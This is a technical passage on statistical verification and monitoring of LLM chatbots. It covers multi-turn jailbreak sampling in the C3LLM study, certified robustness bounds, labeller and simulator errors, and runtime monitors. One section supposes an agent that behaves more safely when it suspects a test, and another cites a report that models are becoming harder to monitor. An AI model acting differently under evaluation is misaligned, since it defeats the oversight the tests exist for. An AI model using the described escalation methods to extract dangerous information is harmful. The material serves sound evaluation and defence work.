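At 10,000 conversations a day, keeping the probability of a bad conversation below 1% still allows almost 100 harmed users daily, while keeping it below 1 in 10,000 allows fewer than one on average.

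How long 30,000 conversations take depends on the agent. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) ran the statistical model checker MultiVeStA on a population simulation, first with conventional agents and then with an LLM controlling one of them. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the LLM and 8,917 seconds with it. At that speed, 300 runs would take 37 hours and 30,000 would take five months. Most chatbots reply faster than that, and separate machines can share the work because the runs are independent.

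### Deciding when to stop

The sample sizes in the table are valid only if the shop picks one in advance. Suppose it plans 299 conversations, sees one failure, and continues to 473, the size that allows one failure. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1% rises from 5% to about 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

When a user specifies how narrow the confidence interval should be, many tools make a similar mistake by recomputing it after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues found that only 2 of the 10 tools offering this kind of calculation used a sound method by default. MultiVeStA was among the other eight, so the confidence intervals from the LLM simulation may be slightly too optimistic.

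A sound way to stop early is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The shop chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, say 0.05 and 0.09. After each conversation, it updates a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable rate divided by their probability under the acceptable rate. A bad conversation multiplies the ratio by 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.91/0.95 ≈ 0.958. With error rates of about 5% in each direction, the assistant fails if the ratio reaches 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19. It would pass after 69 clean conversations in a row, and each bad conversation would add about 14 to the number of clean ones needed. If the true rate lies between 0.05 and 0.09, the test doesn't guarantee which verdict it will reach.

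### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Ordinary sampling produces almost entirely clean conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this wasted sampling with importance sampling, which draws replies from a different model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference. If the real assistant gives a certain harmful reply with probability 0.01 and the substitute gives it with probability 0.5, each such reply counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If the substitute gives that reply 52 times in 100 samples, the estimated rate is 52 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.0104.

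The estimate is correct on average only if the substitute can produce every harmful reply that the real model can. If it produces some of them very rarely, most samples will miss them, and the estimate will usually be too low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to build a good substitute by sampling only from the original model. The method periodically moves the sampling budget towards unfinished texts that look likely to become harmful, judging by the model's internal activations. In the paper's experiments, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. Both methods give some outcomes more weight than others, so the Clopper–Pearson formula no longer applies.

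Another option is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of many queries was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they found rose predictably with the number of queries they tried, which let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast is useful for planning, but it gives less assurance than a confidence bound because it relies on the trend continuing.

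### C3LLM: hostile conversations

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes C3LLM, the most direct application of statistical model checking to conversations. C3LLM estimates how often an LLM reveals dangerous information when someone asks it five questions in a row. The main experiments used 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime, each with one harmful target request.

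For each scenario, other LLMs named people and books connected with the target and wrote milder questions about them. This gave 100 questions, which form the nodes of a query graph. An edge joins two questions if their meanings are related but not nearly identical, which the researchers defined as a similarity score between 0.4 and 0.8. They then drew sequences of five different questions in four ways:

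- **Random:** Each question is equally likely to be any of the unused ones. With probability 0.2, a jailbreak (text designed to get around safety training) precedes it.
- **Path:** The last question can be any of the 100. The program then works backwards along edges, choosing a random unused neighbour each time.
- **Path to target:** This works in the same way, but the last question must be similar to the harmful target.
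- **Adaptive:** The program starts anywhere and moves along edges. If the LLM answers, neighbours at least as close to the target get 2.5 times the weight of the others. If the LLM refuses, the extra weight goes to neighbours further from the target.

For every scenario and every way of drawing questions, the researchers held 50 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the target information, and the Clopper–Pearson formula gave a 95% interval. The table shows the median lower and upper ends for the cybercrime scenarios, rounded to whole percentages:

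| Model | Random | Path | Path to target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

The highest figure, a lower bound of just over 70% for DeepSeek-R1, corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. This figure is a median over 40 scenarios, so the bound is lower in some of them. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so about 80 of the 1,632 intervals in the main experiments could miss it even if everything worked as intended.

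Fifty conversations are enough to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's rate of harmful conversations from Nova Premier's, but the intervals are wide. When none of the 50 conversations is harmful, the interval is 0–7%, so a rate of 7% is still possible. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the intervals seemed to stabilise at about that size, but for a rate near one half, 100 conversations would make the interval about 30% narrower. Three of the six researchers work at Amazon, which makes Nova Premier. The team attributes the model's low rates largely to built-in filters that block unsafe content.

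They also compared the lower bounds with the share of single questions that produced a harmful answer. A five-question conversation is more likely to contain a harmful answer than a single question is. If each question had an independent 10% chance of producing one, 41% of conversations would contain at least one. For DeepSeek-R1, the bound was at least five percentage points above the single-question rate in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime scenario and distribution. Compared with fixed five-question conversations built from the same questions, which are a fairer baseline, the bound was at least five points higher in only 22 of the 160 combinations for DeepSeek-R1 and in none for Nova Premier.

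### Which conversations a bound covers

The results depend on how the questions are drawn. DeepSeek-R1 looks worse than Mistral Large under the random distribution but slightly better under the adaptive one. Claude Sonnet 4's median lower bound rises from 3% under the random distribution to 20% under the adaptive one. None of these figures estimates how often ordinary users receive dangerous information, because those users don't choose questions in any of these ways.

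Wang and colleagues also suggest that an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 implies that at least 40% of all sequences can produce a harmful reply. That follows only if every sequence is equally likely, as it is under the random method, which draws uniformly from the roughly 9 billion ordered sequences of five different questions. Even then, some of the sequences in that 40% might produce a harmful reply only rarely.

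The path distributions don't give sequences equal probability, although each step chooses evenly among the available neighbours. Take a small graph in which one central question has edges to four others, and those four have no edges to each other. A two-question path can have the centre first or last, so there are eight possible sequences. The program picks the last question first, with probability 1/5 for each:

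- If it picks one of the four outer questions, the centre must come before it. Each of these four sequences has probability 0.2.
- If it picks the centre, any of the four outer questions can come before it. Each of these four sequences has probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

If the LLM always fails on two of the sequences that start at the centre and never on the others, the probability of failure is 0.4, although only two of the eight sequences (25%) lead to harm.

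A shop faces the same problem when its customers differ from its test users. In the pharmacy model, the probability of receiving harmful approval is 0.094 for ordinary users and 0.44 for users who never accept the advice and ask again up to three times. If one customer in ten were that persistent, the overall rate would be 0.129. Testing only with ordinary users would not reveal this higher rate, however many conversations were sampled.

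Some bounds carry over to a different population. If no conversation is more than r times as likely in deployment as in the test, the rate of harm is at most r times as high. With r = 3, an upper limit of 1% in the test becomes 3% in deployment. A value of r is hard to justify, because r is infinite if deployment includes any kind of conversation that the test never does.

### Guarantees against an adaptive attacker

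C3LLM averages over attackers who follow a fixed random procedure. A worst-case guarantee has to cover an attacker who reads every reply and picks the most damaging next message. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety*, Liu and colleagues build such a guarantee from the safety of single turns.

The earlier figure of 0.60 over ten turns assumes that the next turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, from any safe point in the conversation and for any message the attacker may send. The probability that all ten turns are safe is the product of ten such probabilities, each conditional on the earlier turns being safe, so it is at least 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With the same per-turn probability, a guarantee of 0.90 would cover only two turns. Guaranteeing 0.90 over ten turns would require each turn to be safe with probability of about 0.99.

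The true probability may be much higher, because 0.95 is the figure for the worst point in the conversation. Liu and colleagues group similar conversations by turning each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and clustering these lists with a standard algorithm. They then need the lowest safety of a turn that stays within a group and the lowest safety of a turn that crosses to a different group. The guarantee is the product of these figures along the worst allowed route.

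In the 20-turn example where grouping doubled the guarantee, 17 turns stay within a group and are each safe with probability 0.98, while three cross between groups and are each safe with probability 0.7. The guarantee is therefore 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 0.24, compared with 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 without groups. The comparison isn't quite consistent, because the calculation without groups must use the lowest safety probability of any turn. If some crossings are safe with probability only 0.7, the guarantee without groups would be 0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008, not 0.12.

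The gain from grouping also depends on the limit of three crossings. An attacker who could switch groups on every turn would bring the guarantee back down to 0.0008, so a shop would need a reason to believe that users cannot keep moving the conversation between groups.

Liu and colleagues construct a system to prove that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Each turn is safe with probability p, regardless of what the user writes or what happened before, so the probability of staying safe for k turns is exactly p^k. Someone who knows only that every turn has at least a 95% chance of being safe can't rule out that the agent behaves like this system.

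Across the six older models tested, the guarantee over five turns ranged from 0.28 for Vicuna-7B to 0.55 for GPT-4o, and over ten turns from 0.08 to 0.32. The attacker can change at most five characters in each reference message, which is enough to misspell "ibuprofen" but not to add "my doctor says it's fine". Raising the limit to seven characters lowered the five-turn guarantee for Llama 2 from 0.36 to 0.24.

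### What the samples can support

The theorem requires the *lowest* safety over all conversations in a group and all permitted edits. There are too many combinations to test, so Liu and colleagues applied random edits to get 100 prompts per group and used the share of safe replies instead. This share measures the model's safety under random typing errors, whereas an attacker would look for the edit that works best.

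Safety estimated by sampling can be much higher than worst-case safety. Suppose one permitted edit in 10,000 always produces a harmful reply. A sample of 100 random edits would miss it 99% of the time, and the estimated safety would then be 1 even though the worst-case safety is 0.

The shares are also uncertain estimates of the average. If 98 of 100 replies are safe, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.93. Using 0.93 instead of 0.98 in the 20-turn example reduces the guarantee from 0.24 to about 0.10, even if the 0.7 for crossings is exact. Liu and colleagues use the lower end of an interval for one quantity, the probability that a turn is safe and keeps the conversation far enough from the unsafe region. But that interval also comes from sampled messages and doesn't bound the probability for the worst message.

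The theorem still holds, and it would give a valid guarantee with true worst-case figures. The published numbers are better read as estimates of safety under random edits. In simulated attacks, the models stayed safe more often than the guarantee required, but this doesn't confirm the worst-case claim because the attacks did not search for the most damaging edit. They used random edits, in some cases on top of scripted messages that became gradually more harmful.

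GPT-4o stayed safe for ten turns in 62 of 100 scripted attacks. This gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.72 for the probability that it stays safe for ten turns against attacks drawn in the same way. The uncertainty is therefore about 0.10 in either direction, while Liu and colleagues put it at 0.05 at most.

### Users who can keep partial progress

Some harms occur only if the customer succeeds at several steps. For example, a customer who wants a large quantity of a restricted medicine might have to get the assistant to accept a false prescription, waive the quantity limit and place the order. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk over many attempts depends heavily on what the customer loses after a refusal.

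Suppose the customer has 30 attempts, each at a single step, and each attempt works with probability 0.1. If every refusal sends the customer back to the beginning, success requires three successful attempts in a row. Such a run can end at any of 28 attempts, from the third to the thirtieth, so the probability of success is at most 28 × 0.1^3 = 0.028. If the customer instead keeps each completed step, any three successful attempts among the 30 are enough, and the probability of success is 0.59.

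The same test results can therefore justify very different limits on use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published evaluation of two Gemini 1.0 models on a potentially dangerous task with four steps. Testers had started the agent ten times at the beginning of each step, and it failed every time. These 40 trials contain no dangerous success, and the question is how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answers are:

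| What a failed attempt erases | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Only that attempt | 10 |

The limit of 169 attempts follows from a short calculation. If every step has the same success probability, forty failures in a row are plausible at this confidence level only if that probability is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088. Four successes in a row then have a probability of at most 0.088^4 ≈ 0.00006, and unequal step probabilities give a smaller product. Such a run can end at 166 places within 169 attempts, so the probability of seeing one stays just under 1%. A more exact computer search extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the probability of that passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

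The gap widens with stricter requirements. To show that a four-step task has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completion over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed trials if each failure erases all of the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps it.

Chat users can often keep their progress after a refusal, because many interfaces let them regenerate a reply or edit their last message and try again from the same point. Even if the assistant ends the conversation, a user may be able to paste the useful part of an earlier answer into a new conversation. The shop should therefore use the stricter figure unless its own system makes users start again, for example by storing the state of an order and deleting it after a refusal. Sampling complete conversations would miss this risk if the test users never retry from the middle.

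The calculation also relies on the strong assumption that the measured limit for each step still holds after the agent has completed the earlier ones. Under that assumption, testing the steps separately puts the probability of success below 0.00006 per trial, whereas forty failed trials of the whole task would only put it below 0.088. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't check this assumption.

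A common cause can break the assumption that steps succeed independently. Suppose 1% of users know a phrase that makes the assistant agree to anything. In tests with randomly chosen users, each step would succeed 1% of the time, and multiplying the rates for two steps would give 1 in 10,000. In fact, 1 user in 100 would complete both, because the same phrase works on both steps.

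## Testing whether a verdict holds for the deployed agent

A path from a model checker may not hold for the agent customers use if the model lacks a fact. A probability from a learned model may be wrong if the labeller mislabelled replies, and a bound from sampled conversations may be wrong if the test users behaved unlike real ones. Counterexamples are the easiest verdicts to test, because the shop can try them on the agent.

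### Replaying a counterexample

In one counterexample, the user mentions the blood thinner, the assistant warns, the user asks again and the assistant approves. To replay it, a tester turns each user move into a message. If the model came from transcripts, the tester can reuse what real users wrote at those points. Otherwise someone has to write the messages, preferably in several wordings, since each move stands for many possible messages.

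The tester sends the path's user messages to the agent with the same prompt, tools and sampling settings as in deployment, and counts how often the violation appears. A path with probability p appears at least once in n replays with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.05, this probability reaches 95% after 59 replays.

In a replay, the tester fixes the user's turns, so p should include only the probabilities of the assistant's replies. In the pharmacy model, the checker's probability of 0.049 for the path S, K, N, Y2 includes the 0.30 chance that the user asks again after the warning. The tester always asks again, so p is 0.99 × 0.98 × 1/6 ≈ 0.16, and 17 replays are enough.

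A fixed script of user messages can stop making sense partway through. If the assistant asks about the dose instead of giving a warning, the scripted reply "Can I take it anyway?" no longer fits. The tester can avoid this by saving a transcript that ends with the warning and restarting from there. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *DIALFORK* to build a benchmark. They reran simulated conversations with the same random seed, which reproduced the earlier turns apart from minor rewordings, and changed the agent's instructions at a chosen turn.

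If the violation appears, the shop has a transcript of a real failure and can start on the repair. If it doesn't appear in 59 replays, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the probability of the violation is below about 5% for those messages. The path may still be possible, but the replays can show that the model is wrong. If the model's figure of 0.16 were correct, 59 clean replays in a row would happen only about three times in 100,000.

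### Splitting a state and checking again

When a replay contradicts the model, the usual cause is a missing fact. Counterexample-guided refinement looks for it as follows:

1. Find the last state on the path that the agent reaches in the replays.
2. Collect the conversations that gave the model its next move from that state.
3. Look for a fact that separates those conversations from the replays.
4. Add the fact to the state, relabel the transcripts, estimate the probabilities again and rerun the check.

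Suppose the tester asks "Can I take it anyway?" 59 times and the assistant never gives in. The learned model took its move from N to Y2 from 78 repeat requests, of which 13 succeeded. The modeller reads all 78 and finds this invented pattern:

| What the user says when asking again | Requests | Assistant gave in |
|---|---|---|
| "I've taken it before without any trouble" | 26 | 13 |
| Anything else | 52 | 0 |

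The missing fact is whether the user has claimed to have taken ibuprofen safely before. The modeller splits N in two, and the checker returns a new path that includes the claim. The assistant is expected to give in on about half of the replays of this path, so five replays are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it do so. The fault was real, but the first replays didn't reproduce it because they used the wrong messages. In other cases the split removes the path, for example when merging had joined the beginning of one conversation to the end of another.

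Anyone who searches 13 transcripts for a common feature will probably find one, even if it has no effect on the assistant, so the modeller should test the split on new conversations before relying on it. The modeller also shouldn't set the probability that the assistant gives in to other requests to zero, because with no successes in 52 requests, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

Refinement eventually ends for a finite system because there are only so many facts to add, but conversations have no such limit, and splitting a state leaves fewer observations for each new state. Refinement can reasonably stop when new conversations match the model's predictions closely enough that the remaining errors could not change the verdict.

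### Errors in the labels

Replays and samples both need someone or something to decide whether a conversation contains a violation. When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate labeller produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a violation, and the labeller detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. For 10,000 conversations, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
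|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 |
| No violation | 198 | 9,702 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged conversations (31%) are real violations. Overall, 2.88% of conversations are flagged, almost three times the true violation rate of 1%.

There is a simple correction. If q is the share flagged, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the true rate is

p = (q − f) / (d − f).

This gives 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, which is correct. But the correction needs an accurate value of f. Suppose the shop estimated f by having a pharmacist read 200 clean conversations, of which the labeller had flagged four. The 95% interval for f would then run from 0.6% to 5.0%. Since this includes 2.88%, the shop couldn't rule out that every alarm was false. A better approach is to have the pharmacist read all 288 flagged conversations and identify the false alarms directly. Finding the ten missed violations is harder,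 because a random sample of 300 unflagged conversations would contain none of them about three times in four.

Even a low error rate per turn can produce a high error rate per conversation. If a labeller wrongly flags 2% of clean turns, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of clean ten-turn conversations.

Published labellers vary widely in accuracy. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) used GPT-4o to find breakdowns, the turns at which a conversation becomes difficult to continue. Its labels differed from those of human annotators on about 33% of English turns and 16% of Japanese ones. Giving it a list of error types raised the share of English breakdowns it found from 73% to 82%, but also slightly raised the share of its alarms that were false.

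Accuracy on synthetic conversations can be a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested detectors of harm that builds up over several turns. Two open safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, both had an AUROC of about 1 on synthetic conversations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On human-written conversations, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. The human-written test may also be too easy, because its harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, and a detector could partly be recognising the collection. The shop should measure its labeller on its own customers' conversations.

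### Recognising departures from a procedure

Some violations contain no false or harmful sentence. For example, an assistant that books a viewing before asking which flat the customer wants has skipped a step, even though "Your viewing is booked" is a normal reply. *DIALFORK* measures how well detectors recognise such violations from the text alone.

Burdisso and colleagues built a dataset of 36,278 simulated dialogues covering 24 tasks, such as booking a hotel room or a doctor's appointment. They started with 2,134 dialogues that follow the procedure and made 16 altered versions of each, using four kinds of fault at four starting points. In the altered versions, the agent follows the procedure for a different task, repeats or skips steps, pursues another goal, or adds a conflicting habit such as confirming every detail. Thirty people checked a sample and placed the start of the fault within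 one turn of the true point in 77% of cases.

The simplest detectors read one turn at a time. They sort each turn into a type, and learn from normal dialogues how often each type follows the previous two. They raise an alarm when a turn is very improbable or suddenly much less probable than the one before. Burdisso and colleagues compared them with five open LLMs that read the complete dialogue:

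| Detector | Departures flagged | False alarms on normal dialogues | Average distance from the true starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn statistics | 93–95% | 12–16% | 1.9–2.2 turns |
| LLM with the whole dialogue | 72–83% | 10–30% | 4.5–6.5 turns |
| LLM with the whole dialogue and the written procedure | 93–97% | 17–82% | 1.8–2.6 turns |

Giving the LLMs the written procedure increased both detections and false alarms for all five. A shop that gives its rules to an LLM judge should therefore expect it to flag some conversations that were fine.

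If 1% of real conversations departed from the procedure, only about one in 14 alarms from the statistical detectors would be correct. The researchers had set the alarm thresholds to flag about 5% of the normal dialogues used for training, but the detectors flagged more than twice that share of new normal dialogues. Real departures may also be harder to detect than those in *DIALFORK*, where the faulty instruction stays in effect until the end of the dialogue, for 8 to 21 turns on average. A real assistant may skip one step and then carry on normally.

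### How realistic the test users are

In the pharmacy model, users ask again after a warning with probability 0.30. Keeping the assistant the same and changing only the users gives:

| Probability that the user asks again | Probability of harmful approval |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.058 |
| 0.30 | 0.094 |
| 0.60 | 0.224 |

With a limit of 0.09, the assistant passes only with the least persistent users. If the 0.30 came from simulated users, a twofold error would matter more than most of the statistical uncertainty in the earlier sections.

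Errors of that size do occur. In *TRACER*, 51% of real customers talking to businesses on a mobile app left their contact details. When six general-purpose LLMs played the customers, the share ranged from 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.7% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. A small model trained to imitate the customers' messages left details only 12% of the time. Further training that rewarded realistic decisions over the whole conversation raised this to 50.5%. Even then, the simulated and real rates differed by an average of 16.5 percentage points within groups of similar customers, so an accurate overall rate can hide large errors for particular kinds of customer.

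Simulated users can also be too competent. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, then had GPT-4o play the people. The simulation greatly overestimated how often people reached the right answer, because it did not reproduce their mistakes. GPT-4o always answered some of the questions correctly when it received the full text, but more than 300 of people's conversations about those questions ended in a wrong answer. In 64% of those conversations, GPT-4o had given a wrong answer or no clear one. People often asked a related but different question, or left out an important detail.

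A pharmacy customer could ask for "something for a headache" and forget to mention their blood thinner. A simulated customer whose instructions mention the blood thinner will probably bring it up, so the simulation may miss the most dangerous conversations. In *ChatBench*, fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on held-out questions from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama 3.1 8B.

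Most simulated users are also cooperative. *ChatChecker* adds difficult ones, whose personas push the chatbot to its limits while still behaving like people. Mayr and colleagues ran 50 conversations of each kind with two assistants, and GPT-4o counted the breakdowns:

| Assistant | Simulated users | Conversations with a breakdown | Breakdowns per 100 agent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | Ordinary | 38% | 3 |
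| Goal-setting | Difficult | 66% | 13 |
| Travel and booking | Ordinary | 68% | 25 |
| Travel and booking | Difficult | 92% | 23 |

The goal-setting assistant did much worse with difficult users, with 13% of its turns flagged compared with 3% for ordinary users. The booking assistant's rate per turn hardly changed, so more of its conversations may have been affected only because they were longer. These counts come from the detector that misjudged a third of English turns. But it flagged so few of the goal-setting assistant's turns with ordinary users that false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the rise, unless the detector makes more errors on difficult conversations.

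*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The results are easier to reconcile if one separates comparing assistants from estimating probabilities. *TRACER*'s trained simulator ranked seven assistants almost exactly as human role-players did (rank correlation 0.955). A simulator that is too persistent may still correctly identify which of two assistants gives in more often, even though it overestimates both rates.

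*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) offers a way to audit a simulator before using it. To provide a human baseline for 31 LLM simulators, 451 people took the simulated user's place in 165 tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Each simulator was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and feedback resembled people's. The shop can do a smaller version of this by comparing how often simulated and real customers ask again. Until it has real data, it should report its verdict for a range of these rates, as in the pharmacy table above.

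### When a verdict expires

A verdict applies to one version of the agent, with one set of labels and one kind of user. Some changes affect only part of the evidence:

| What changes | What the shop has to repeat |
|---|---|
| The LLM, its prompt or its sampling settings | Every measurement of the agent's replies, but not a check of rules that a program enforces |
| The tools | The check of the written rules, since a new tool adds moves, and the measurements of replies |
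| The labeller | The labels on stored transcripts and everything computed from them |
| The customers | The user model, and any sample of complete conversations |

Even a small change, such as adding a sentence to the prompt asking the assistant to be friendlier, might make it give in more often. The shop can't tell without measuring, so it should keep its counterexamples and replay them after each change, as software developers do with tests for old bugs. Replays catch only faults the shop has already found, so it also needs a new sample of ordinary conversations.

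A shop that rents its LLM may not know when the model has changed. Burdisso and colleagues chose an open model for their benchmark partly because companies can change a closed model without changing its name. To detect changes, the shop could run 200 standard test conversations every week. If harmful approval normally occurs in 8.5% of them, it should expect 17 cases and could investigate whenever there are 25 or more. That threshold would cause a false alarm in fewer than 4% of weeks and detect a doubling of the rate more than 95% of the time. Two hundred conversations a week would be far too few for a harm that normally occurs once in 1,000.

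*DIALFORK* also tests measures that compare whole sets of conversations, which could reveal a change without anyone labelling violations. One of them, FlowKL, learns from reference conversations which types of turn follow which, then measures how far a new set departs from that pattern. Its ranking of sets of altered dialogues by how early the fault began agreed well with the true order (0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But every dialogue in those sets was faulty, and such a measure would probably not detect a new fault that occurs in one conversation in a hundred.

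### Agents that suspect a test

All of this testing assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. The assumption fails if the agent behaves more carefully when it suspects it is being tested.

An agent may behave differently when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in most test conversations, few of them show how it behaves otherwise. Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations, the overall rate in testing is about 0.3%. A sample of 300 would then have a 41% chance of containing no harm, which would lead the testers to conclude that the rate is below 1%. If the agent suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in deployment is 4.8%. Running more test conversations of the same kind would estimate the 0.3% rate more precisely but wouldn't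 reveal the deployment rate.

These figures are invented, and an ordinary pharmacy chat may arouse much less suspicion. The shop can reduce the risk by making tests resemble normal use, for instance by continuing real transcripts with the deployed prompt and tools instead of inventing dramatic scenarios. It should also compare the violation rates in tests and in deployment. A large gap would mean that the verdict doesn't hold, even if the cause were something else, such as unrealistic test users.

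### Monitoring what nobody modelled

Some conversations will follow paths missing from both the models and the tests. Runtime monitoring covers these because it needs only a rule and the conversation in progress. For example, the repaired refund model did not include a customer who obtains a promise and then corrects the purchase date. A monitor for "never refuse a refund after promising it" would still catch the refusal before the customer sees it. By then the agent has made a promise it shouldn't keep, so the program would have to pass the conversation to a person.

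RV4Chatbot, which Gatti and colleagues built in 2024, is an early monitoring design for chatbots that sort messages into fixed intents. It sends the monitor the user's intent before the chatbot chooses an action, and then the action before the chatbot carries it out. If either breaks a rule, the chatbot explains the problem and waits for another message. The version for Google's Dialogflow works this way, but in the version for Rasa, another chatbot platform, the monitor can't stop the chatbot until just after it takes a forbidden action.

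Gatti and colleagues tested their monitor on a chatbot that places machines on a simulated factory floor. One rule forbids adding an object where another already stands. This rule would be hard to model check, since a floor with 100 positions has 2^100 combinations of free and occupied places. The monitor follows only one conversation, so it only has to track which positions are taken. Another rule requires the classifier to be more than 60% confident about each message, which gives some protection against labelling errors. The monitor worked as expected and caused no noticeable delay in a 12-message test. This is weak evidence about LLM agents, which they left to future work.

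*Grounded Continuation* extends monitoring to free text, using its map of what supports each claim. The program finds the claim a reply makes and follows the links to everything that supports it. The reply passes only if its claim and all the supporting claims still hold. Suppose the pharmacy customer explains that the blood thinner was a misunderstanding, and the assistant later repeats that ibuprofen is unsafe. The program follows the link from the warning to the claim about the blood thinner, finds that the customer has withdrawn it, and flags the reply. A reply that matches no recorded claim also fails, so the monitor might flag useful new advice.

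The walk through the map is provably correct and needs no LLM. Finding what depends on a withdrawn claim took less than a microsecond even after 2,000 turns. Nearly all the cost and risk of error come from the LLM that builds the map. On a benchmark of explicit edits to a set of facts, GPT-4o registered the removal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. On a 13-turn conversation between engineers, the best of four LLMs labelled all the operations in a turn correctly only 63% of the time. On the four turns where the status of a claim or the participants' understanding changed, the best score was 50%. One short conversation is a small test, but a pharmacy chat is probably closer to the engineers' conversation than to a list of edits.

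The main experiments test whether an LLM answers questions better when given the claims that still stand, rather than whether the check blocks bad replies. On questions about changed facts that required linking several facts, accuracy was 64% to 74%, compared with 4% to 13% for ordinary text retrieval. On long open-domain conversations, the benefit appeared only where someone had revised a relevant claim. The average score in those cases rose from 0.202 with retrieval to 0.249. Where every claim still stood, it was 0.347, compared with 0.353 for retrieval. A shop would still have to measure how many bad replies the check stops and how many good ones it blocks.

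Developers also use LLMs to monitor other LLMs by reading their actions and reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its pre-release tests of advanced models indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor that reads only messages and actions, such as RV4Chatbot or SpecGuard, does not depend on honest reasoning, but it can detect a problem only after the agent has written the reply or chosen the action.

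Monitoring can also show where the dialogue model is incomplete. The program follows each live conversation through the model and records any turn that matches none of the allowed moves. From that turn on, the earlier check no longer covers the conversation, even if nothing bad has happened. The shop can switch to a cautious scripted reply or bring in a pharmacist, and keep the transcript. Once several customers have made the same unmodelled move, such as asking about ibuprofen for someone else, the modeller can add it to the model and run the check again.
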